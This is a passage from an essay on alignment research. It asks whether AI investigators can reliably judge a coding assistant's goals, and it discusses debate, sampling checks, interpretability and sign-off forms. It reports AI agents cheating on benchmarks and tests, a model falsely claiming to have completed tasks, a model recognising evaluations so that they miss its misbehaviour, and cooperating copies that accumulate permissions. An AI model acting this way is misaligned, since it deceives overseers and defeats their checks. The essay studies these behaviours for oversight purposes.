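Even sound pieces of research can add up to a bad conclusion. Bowkis and colleagues imagine ten papers, each with evidence that a new AI system isn't scheming. The combined case is strong if the papers are independent, but if they all rely on the same mistaken theory of how AI systems behave, the same error undermines all of them. Similarly, ten reports based on probes, steering and patching would not strengthen the company's case if they all relied on the assumption that the acceptance feature tracks acceptance, when it really tracks the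 length of the proposed change.

People share assumptions too, as Bowkis and colleagues acknowledge. Nineteenth-century physicists widely accepted that light travels through an invisible medium, the aether, until experiments and a new theory changed their minds. Bowkis and colleagues think science usually recovers from such mistakes because later results expose them. They worry that in alignment, the result that exposes a mistake could be the deployment of a dangerous system. They also expect AIs doing research to share more errors than people do, because copies of one model have the same weights and training. This is plausible, but they don't measure the difference.

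Agreement between investigators still helps guard against errors that vary from one investigator to the next, such as a coding mistake, an unlucky sample or an early fixation on one explanation. The company could make agreement stronger evidence by giving some investigators different evidence and different accounts of what a goal is, so that they share fewer assumptions.

### Debate and smaller questions

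In AI debate, which Irving and colleagues proposed in 2018, two equally capable systems argue for opposite answers and a person or a weaker AI judges them. Unlike a vote, a debate requires each system to answer the other's objections. The hope is that a judge who couldn't have found the flaw in an argument can recognise it when an opponent points it out.

Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, tested this on little-known scientific and technological developments. Their five experiments involved 507 people, about half of whom were led to start with a false belief about the topic. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 debated, taking three turns each of at most 100 words. People who read a debate went from 41.3 to 57.6 per cent correct, while those who questioned a single AI that argued for one answer didn't improve. When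 groups read a debate and took a weighted vote, accuracy rose from 45.8 to 65.3 per cent.

The gain for people is encouraging, though 57.6 per cent is not far above guessing. AI judges showed no consistent benefit. GPT-5.2 improved from 84.9 to 90.4 per cent, while Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3 to 78.9, a drop that could be due to chance. A company that replaced the human judge with a cheaper model might lose the benefit. Carro and colleagues used questions with known answers, so they could tell when a judge had been persuaded of something false, but nobody could check a debate about the coding assistant's goal in this way.

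Debate should help most when the dispute depends on something the judge can check. If one debater says that the assistant wants approval, the other can point out that approval brought permissions in all 1,000 tests, which undermines the claim and takes the judge a minute to confirm. But a dishonest debater may build a long argument containing a mistake that the opponent can't locate, which researchers call an *obfuscated argument*. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (2026) describes a protocol from 2025 that avoids this when a problem splits into sufficiently stable sub-problems, roughly ones where a small error in one part doesn't overturn the whole answer. A goal claim may not qualify, because the result of a single test, or doubt about what that test measured, can change the verdict.

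Even honest debaters can mislead a judge. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (2026) points out that the framing of true evidence affects how people interpret it. Two debaters could accurately describe the same feature, one saying that the assistant "monitors the reviewer's reactions" and the other that it "estimates whether the code is acceptable".

The checker could also split the claim into smaller questions herself:

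- Does the feature track the code reviewer's acceptance, or only the length of the change?
- Does weakening the feature alter which fix the assistant writes?
- Did the assistant expect the automatic grant?
- Are the tests enough like the work the assistant will do on the production systems?
- Has anyone left out a serious rival goal?

An experiment can largely answer the questions about the feature's effect and the assistant's expectation. The other two questions, whether the tests are representative and whether the list of rivals is complete, are much like the original one. Bowkis and colleagues think splitting a task is still worthwhile if each part is easier to judge than the whole, but they consider it an open question whether this kind of research can be split this way.

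Someone then has to combine the answers. Suppose the claim needs all five answers to be right, and each has a 90 per cent chance of being right. If the errors are independent, the chance that all five are right is 0.9⁵, or about 59 per cent. Depending on how the errors are related, it could be from 50 to 90 per cent. Bowkis and colleagues say that existing protocols don't deal with this satisfactorily, since they mostly assume that recombining the parts is straightforward.

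### Which parts people judge well

In *Can we safely automate alignment research?* (2025), Joe Carlsmith is more hopeful than Bowkis and colleagues because he thinks people can evaluate much of alignment research fairly well. He distinguishes three kinds of work. In "number go up" work, a clear metric shows whether something has improved. In normal science, people have to interpret results, but they can test an interpretation with further experiments. In conceptual research, such as philosophy or forecasting the distant future, people rely on thinking and arguing, without a final result that shows who was right.

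Carlsmith thinks humans have a strong record in normal science, where they have made clear progress and recognised experts often agree. He considers the record weaker in conceptual research, where disagreements persist for a very long time. He groups a lot of alignment research, including interpretability, with normal science and is optimistic about automating it.

A claim about the coding assistant's goal draws on both normal science and conceptual research. Normal science can test whether a feature tracks acceptance, and a competent checker who doubts the result can ask for another experiment. It is a conceptual question whether tracking acceptance and acting on it amounts to wanting approval, and the three accounts of goals led to different answers from the same data.

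Carlsmith notes that conceptual questions sometimes become testable, as has happened with several ideas in AI safety. He also expects automated empirical research to improve the methods for evaluating conceptual work, for example by running large numbers of experiments on debate. The automated researchers he has in mind need only match the best human experts, so nobody would have to evaluate work far beyond human ability. But he points out that people trust a colleague partly because they have evidence that the colleague is trying to get things right, and that such evidence is harder to get for an AI.

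Carlsmith disagrees with Bowkis and colleagues less than their conclusions suggest. He accepts that judging a system's safety from varied evidence is partly conceptual work, but he is cautiously optimistic that people can get trustworthy automated researchers without much new conceptual work from AI. Bowkis and colleagues think such judgements are already hard enough to go badly wrong.

*Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, an August 2026 blog post by Chen, Wen and Kirchner on Anthropic's work, shows what AI agents can do as researchers when a metric is available. Each team of five agents, built on Claude Opus 4.8, worked on one of ten alignment failures, such as deception or giving in to a user's mistaken opinion. The agents proposed training methods and spent about half an hour training a small model with each. Each method then received a score based on three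 to five public benchmarks. The score rewarded methods that improved results on all the benchmarks and ruled out any that significantly harmed the model's general abilities.

For all ten failures, the top-scoring method also beat the untrained model on a benchmark the agents had never seen. Chen and colleagues collected 30 ideas for seven of the failures from 28 experienced researchers, and the agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven. Chen and colleagues don't regard this as a direct comparison, because the researchers couldn't revise their ideas after seeing results, and the agents' figure was the best of about 150 attempts.

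The agents produced more methods than a person could check by rerunning them. Chen and colleagues made each agent describe its method in a short paper before it saw any results, and had another AI compare the paper with the code. Their monitors detected cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts. In most of these, the agent had rerun the same method to get a better score by chance.

This success doesn't carry over directly to goal claims. A benchmark decided whether each training method worked, so nobody had to be persuaded by the agent's reasoning. An agent that studies the coding assistant's goal has no equivalent score to improve. If the company rewarded that agent for convincing the safety team, the company would be using the signal that Bowkis and colleagues warn against. A training method can also be useful when nobody knows why it works, but a goal claim is itself an explanation, so it is of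 little use if it's wrong. Chen and colleagues' requirement to write things down in advance does carry over. The company could make the agent record which goals it will consider, and what each predicts, before it runs any experiments.

### Repeating a random sample

The checker could also redo a small part of the agent's work and compare the results. She might pick 60 of the 2,000 experiments at random, rerun them and interpret the results without looking at what the agent wrote. If the agent had misinterpreted 5 per cent of its experiments, the sample would have about a 95 per cent chance of including at least one mistake. So if she finds none, the agent's error rate is probably below 5 per cent.

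That is enough when the experiments are similar, a few mistakes do little harm, and the checker can recognise a mistake. Labelling transcripts is a good example because the overall count will be roughly right even if a few labels are wrong.

Random sampling is poor at finding rare mistakes. Suppose that only four of the 2,000 experiments separated approval from permissions, and that the agent misinterpreted all four. A sample of 60 would have about an 11 per cent chance of including any of them, yet the conclusion depends on those four. The checker should repeat them first, then sample randomly from the rest. But she has to know which experiments matter most, and if she relies on the agent to tell her, she is trusting its judgement on the point she wanted to check.

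The same problem arises if she repeats whole investigations. A company with 200 assistants could have people redo 20 of the investigations from scratch. If the agent had wrongly cleared two of the 200, the sample would have about a 19 per cent chance of including at least one of them.

Repeating the work also doesn't reveal mistakes that the checker shares with the agent. If she uses the agent's label for the acceptance feature, she will probably interpret all 60 experiments as it did, and if the label is wrong, both of them will be wrong. She could guard against this by spending part of her two days testing the label. For example, she could find long changes that the code reviewer accepts and long changes that it rejects, and check whether the feature distinguishes between them.

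## Restating the question so that an AI can answer it

The checker's difficulties all start from the company asking what the assistant wants. Someone who favours delegation can say that this is a poor question for an AI, or for anyone. The company could ask something easier to score, or settle in advance what would count as an answer. It could also decide that it doesn't need to check every answer itself.

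### Asking only what the assistant will do

The company could list the situations that matter to it and ask what the assistant would do in each, instead of asking about the assistant's goals. Will the assistant delete old backups if someone tells it to free up space? Will it request wider permissions than a job needs? Will it tell the reviewer about a fault it noticed in its own code? An AI can predict the answers, and people can score many of the predictions by testing the assistant in a mock system.

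This fits a wider change in interpretability research. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, a 2025 post by Neel Nanda's team at Google DeepMind, makes the best-known case for it. The team had spent much of 2024 on sparse autoencoders, judging progress mainly by how closely they reconstructed a model's activity, and came to think that this had slowed it down. It learned more from practical tests. For example, it had expected classifiers built on autoencoder features to handle unfamiliar data better, but they mostly didn't. The team now recommends tying research to a *proxy task*, an objective task on today's models that shows whether the work is advancing a safety aim.

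Its main example is Anthropic's audit of Claude Sonnet 4.5. The rate of bad behaviour on Anthropic's existing alignment tests had unexpectedly fallen to zero, because Sonnet had become much better at recognising tests. Anthropic's researchers used a single pair of contrasting prompts to find a direction in Sonnet's activity associated with being tested, and subtracted it. Sonnet then misbehaved about 8 per cent of the time. The researchers had only a very incomplete understanding of the model's internals, and they didn't need to say what Sonnet's goals were. In *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, a talk he gave the day after the post appeared, Nanda (2025) uses the same case to argue that simple methods can beat complex ones.

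Even so, the 8 per cent may describe a disrupted model rather than Sonnet in ordinary use, because subtracting a direction might make a model misbehave for an unrelated reason. Google DeepMind calls ruling out such side effects a core difficulty.

Researchers can also train an AI interpreter directly on prediction. *Scalable End-to-End Interpretability* presents one such system, called a Predictive Concept Decoder. According to Barez's *Automated Interpretability-Driven Model Auditing and Control*, one part of the system compresses a model's activity into 16 concepts, and another predicts the model's behaviour from those concepts alone. If the score depends only on the predictions, nobody has to judge whether the concepts are the right ones.

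However, a safety decision also covers situations that nobody listed, which is the main reason for wanting a goal claim. If the company knows that the assistant wants permissions, it has some idea what to expect when a colleague leaves an administrator's password in a file, even if nobody thought to test that. Five hundred correct predictions about other situations may tell the company very little about this one. They also leave some uncertainty about the work they do cover. If the assistant behaves well in all 500 situations sampled at random from its ordinary work, its true rate of bad behaviour could still be as high as 0.6 per cent (three divided by the number of tests gives a rough upper limit at 95 per cent confidence). For an assistant that makes 10,000 changes a year, that would be 60 incidents a year.

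The pragmatists haven't entirely given up questions about motive, either. In a companion post, Google DeepMind imagines a model that introduces a security flaw into monitoring code, and asks how anyone could tell whether it was scheming or just confused. The distinction matters because a developer should sound the alarm only if the model was scheming. The team's shutdown investigation was an early attempt at an easier question of this kind. The team aims to gather evidence on one hypothesis about one incident, not to prove that a model is harmless in general, because it considers interpretability good for qualitative insights but not for complete or precise accounts. This question is narrower than what a model pursues across all situations, but it still concerns what the model was trying to do.

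*The pragmatic interpretability trap*, an essay critical of the approach, argues that it selects for the wrong research. If new methods have to beat tools that never look inside a model, the research that does so will survive whether or not it produces any understanding. This is a reasonable worry, since the company would need understanding in a situation that isn't on its list. But Google DeepMind counts tests of understanding as proxy tasks, such as finding a minimal change to a prompt that stops a model from acting deceptively. It also describes full reverse engineering as one bet among several, and doesn't want everyone to stop working on it.

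A better defence of dropping goals is that a goal claim helps in unlisted situations only if it is true, and the evidence for it comes from listed ones. The company can also fit the job to the list, by letting the assistant act alone in the kinds of situation the company has tested and requiring it to stop and ask in all others. For an assistant that only formats code, the company may never need a goal claim. Production access is harder to restrict this way, because the company wants the assistant to deal with problems that nobody foresaw, and it can't write down in advance how to recognise all of them.

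### Writing the definition in advance

If the company does need a goal claim, it could decide beforehand what the claim means. In the words of Barez and colleagues, "humans set criteria and automation applies them". The company might write that an assistant pursues an outcome if it meets two conditions:

- It makes the choice that serves the outcome in at least 90 per cent of tests where the listed rival goals call for a different choice.
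- Weakening its expectation of the outcome removes this preference.

An investigator agent could apply this definition to all 200 of the company's assistants and couldn't switch to a more convenient one after seeing the results. The results would also be comparable, so the company could say that one version of an assistant meets the definition and the next doesn't.

But a definition that suits one kind of system may not suit another. Suppose the company replaces the assistant with several copies that share the work. One writes fixes that require slightly more access than they should. Another requests whatever access the fixes require, and a third approves any request that matches a fix. No copy goes out of its way to get permissions when tested alone, yet the group steadily acquires them. The agent would correctly report that no copy meets the definition, but this shouldn't reassure the company.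 The July incident raised a similar question, since some agents seemed to act for the group to their own disadvantage.

Other changes could make a definition impossible to apply. Google DeepMind thinks the field will probably move to models that reason in lists of numbers instead of words. A definition that relied on a model's written reasoning would then be useless unless someone found a way to translate the numbers. The team also says alignment researchers often borrow human notions of goals, intent and belief and hope they carry over to models.

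An AI can help detect a poor fit. Barez and colleagues suggest running an automated analysis several times, with different settings or different AI models, and sending inconsistent explanations for review. They also want people to re-evaluate earlier analyses whenever developers fine-tune the model. These precautions are sensible, but they work best when a poor fit makes the results unstable, and in the example with the copies every run would give the same result.

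Somebody therefore has to judge whether the definition suits each new kind of system. This is a much smaller judgement than interpreting 2,000 experiments. It comes up when the company changes the design of its assistants or how it uses them, and a person can largely make it by looking at how the system is built and what it can do.

### Trusting an interpreter on its record

The company might want to hand over that judgement too. In human institutions, no set of rules covers every case, and the philosopher Kate Vredenburgh argues that officials need discretion to deal with the exceptions. An AI interpreter with the same discretion could decide for itself that a definition doesn't fit a group of cooperating copies, and say what to use instead.

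People often trust experts whose work they can't check. Another philosopher, Inkeri Koskinen, points out that scientists constantly depend on results they have no practical way to replicate. She thinks this is reasonable because researchers are accountable to their colleagues, who can examine their procedures and challenge their judgements. Nobody can hold an AI accountable in this way, so she concludes that people can rely on an AI as they rely on an instrument, but can't trust it.

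A supporter of delegation can accept that trust is necessary but deny that only a moral agent can be trusted. On this view, an AI interpreter is trustworthy enough if it can handle cases its rules don't settle, if it handles unusual cases stably and predictably, and if people can find and correct its mistakes. Like a trusted colleague, it need not be transparent at every step.

The company could test whether the interpreter's verdict stays the same when it gets the same findings in a different order or in different words. An interpreter that always made the same mistake would pass this test, so people also need to be able to find its mistakes. To do that, they need some other way of learning what the model's goals are.

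A long record without trouble is good evidence for the interpreter's verdicts only if its mistakes would probably have shown up by now. Suppose the interpreter has cleared 95 assistants and none has caused trouble in its first year, but five of them do seek permissions. If each of the five had a 50 per cent chance of revealing this within the year, the chance that none did would be 0.5⁵, or about 3 per cent. A quiet year would then be good evidence that the interpreter hadn't made that many mistakes. But if opportunities to grab permissions are rare, each might have only a 2 per cent chance of revealing it. The chance of a quiet year would then be 0.98⁵, or about 90 per cent, so a quiet year would be almost as likely if the interpreter was wrong about five assistants as if it was right about all 95.

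Human researchers also face this problem. Bowkis and colleagues observe that later results expose mistakes less reliably in fields such as psychology, where hypotheses are hard to verify, than in physics. Sometimes the honest response is to give no verdict. Apollo Research, an outside evaluator, found nothing egregious in preliminary tests of Claude Opus 4.6, but declined to make a formal assessment because the model's outputs so often included remarks that it might be in a test.

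An AI interpreter seems unlikely to show the same restraint. Bowkis and colleagues report that, on impossible coding tasks, Claude Opus 4.7 tries to cheat the tests 45 per cent of the time and GPT-5.5 falsely claims to have completed the task in 29 per cent of samples. An interpreter with similar habits might name a goal even when the findings don't point to one.

Here the company could build a useful track record, because it can create cases where it knows the right answer. It could mix sets of findings that fit two goals equally well with sets that clearly favour one, and count how often the interpreter answers that it can't tell. If the interpreter confidently picks a goal in the ambiguous cases, the company has good reason not to trust it with the real assistant. A good result would show that the interpreter can recognise the limits of its evidence, at least when the ambiguity is constructed,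 but it wouldn't show that the interpreter is right when it does name a goal.

### Who judges better, and who answers for the judgement

All these doubts also apply to people. The safety team has no answer key for natural goals either, and the researchers who overestimated the signing apes were experienced and well-intentioned. It seems unfair to require a proven record from an AI interpreter before relying on it, but not from the person who would otherwise do the job.

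Nobody has shown that humans are better than AIs at inferring a model's goals from mechanistic findings, which is a strong objection to giving the judgement to a human on those grounds. An AI can read every experiment in a large investigation and consider more rival goals than a tired analyst with a deadline, who may settle for the first explanation that fits.

Bowkis and colleagues argue that errors in automated research will be harder to find than errors in human research, partly because AIs may produce too much work for anyone to see how the results depend on each other, or use arguments that people can't follow. An AI could therefore make fewer errors than people and still leave more of them undetected. Suppose human analysts get 20 of 100 goal claims wrong and their colleagues catch 10 of the mistakes, whereas an AI gets 12 wrong and reviewers catch one. Then 11 of the AI's mistakes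 survive, compared with 10 of the analysts'. The company should care about the mistakes that survive, but at present it can't measure either figure for natural goals.

People may still know things that the AI doesn't. Barez proposes judging an explanation by whether it helps an expert notice when something is wrong. In one example, a medical AI explains that it linked a patient's tiredness to iron deficiency, which is common at the patient's age. The doctor sees the error because she knows the usual assumption doesn't hold for a group this patient belongs to. Barez warns that a system trained only to predict accurately might give explanations that sound correct but don't help anyone catch such errors.

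The safety team has no comparable inside knowledge of the assistant's goals, but it knows which permissions could do serious damage, which reviewers tend to be careless and what the company plans to use the assistant for next year. The team is therefore well qualified to choose which situations and rival goals matter, though it has no special authority on whether a particular feature works as a forecast or an aim.

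Who should answer for the judgement is a separate question. If the assistant wipes a customer's data, the customer can demand an explanation and compensation from the company, and the company can ask the manager who granted access why she did so. Even if the AI interpreter were the better judge, switching it off would compensate nobody, and a person would still have to decide what to do next.

A person can be responsible for a judgement without having done the work behind it, as a hospital director is responsible for blood tests she couldn't perform herself. But a signature doesn't make a claim more accurate, and a manager who signs a report she doesn't understand is only there to take the blame. Before she accepts responsibility, she needs to know which parts of the claim are supported by evidence and which she would be accepting without it.

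### A form for a goal claim

The company could set this out on a single page. Barez and colleagues recommend that reports on a model's internals state how much they covered. For example, a report should say that no deception circuit turned up among the components with the top 10 per cent of attribution scores, rather than that no such circuit exists. A goal claim needs the same care about its rivals and its definition. For the investigator agent's claim about the coding assistant, the page might look like this before anyone has run the decisive tests:

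| Entry | What it says for the coding assistant |
|---|---|
| Claim | The assistant pursues the reviewer's approval and has no separate interest in permissions. |
| Definition used | It makes the choice that serves approval in at least 90 per cent of tests where rival goals call for another choice, and weakening its expectation of approval removes the preference. |
| Findings | In 1,000 tests, it always wrote the fix that reviewers would approve, including 20 fixes with a fault. Strengthening the acceptance feature makes it stop revising sooner. Approval brought permissions every time. Nobody has tested it on production systems. |
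| Rivals considered | Correct code; permissions; avoiding replacement; writing fixes like those that earned approval in training. |
| Tests that would separate them | *Grant test*: one correct fix brings approval but no permissions, and another brings rejection but an automatic grant. A probe checks that the assistant expects the grant. *Fault test*: the reviewer will approve a fix with a fault that the assistant has shown it can find, and reject a correct one. |
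| Predictions made beforehand | *If it wants approval*: it writes the approved fix in at least 90 of 100 runs of each test. *If it wants permissions*: it writes the rejected fix in at least 90 runs of the grant test. *If it wants correct code*: it writes the correct fix in at least 90 runs of the fault test. |
| Judgement that remains | Whether the acceptance feature tracks acceptance or only the length of the change; whether the tests are enough like production work; whether anyone has left out a serious rival. Neither test separates approval from avoiding replacement. |
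| Person who accepts it | The head of engineering, until the company retrains the assistant or changes what it can do. |

An investigator agent could draft everything except the last entry. A person could check much of the draft without repeating the investigation, for example by confirming that the agent recorded its predictions before the tests began. If the assistant wrote the rejected fix in 95 runs of the grant test, the claim would fail, however persuasive the agent's account of the other experiments. If the assistant wrote each fix about half the time, neither prediction would have come true, and the company should report that instead of lowering the threshold.

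People can fill in forms without thinking, and an AI can fill them in fluently, so the company could ask the head of engineering to write, in her own words, what result would make her withdraw the assistant's access. If she can't name one, she probably isn't ready to sign.

She may be able to make some use of the assistant without waiting for the tests. The form shows that the company can't yet tell whether the assistant's goal is approval or permissions, so she could give it limited access to the production systems and make sure that nothing it does, including winning approval, can widen that access. Which of the two goals it has would then matter much less.
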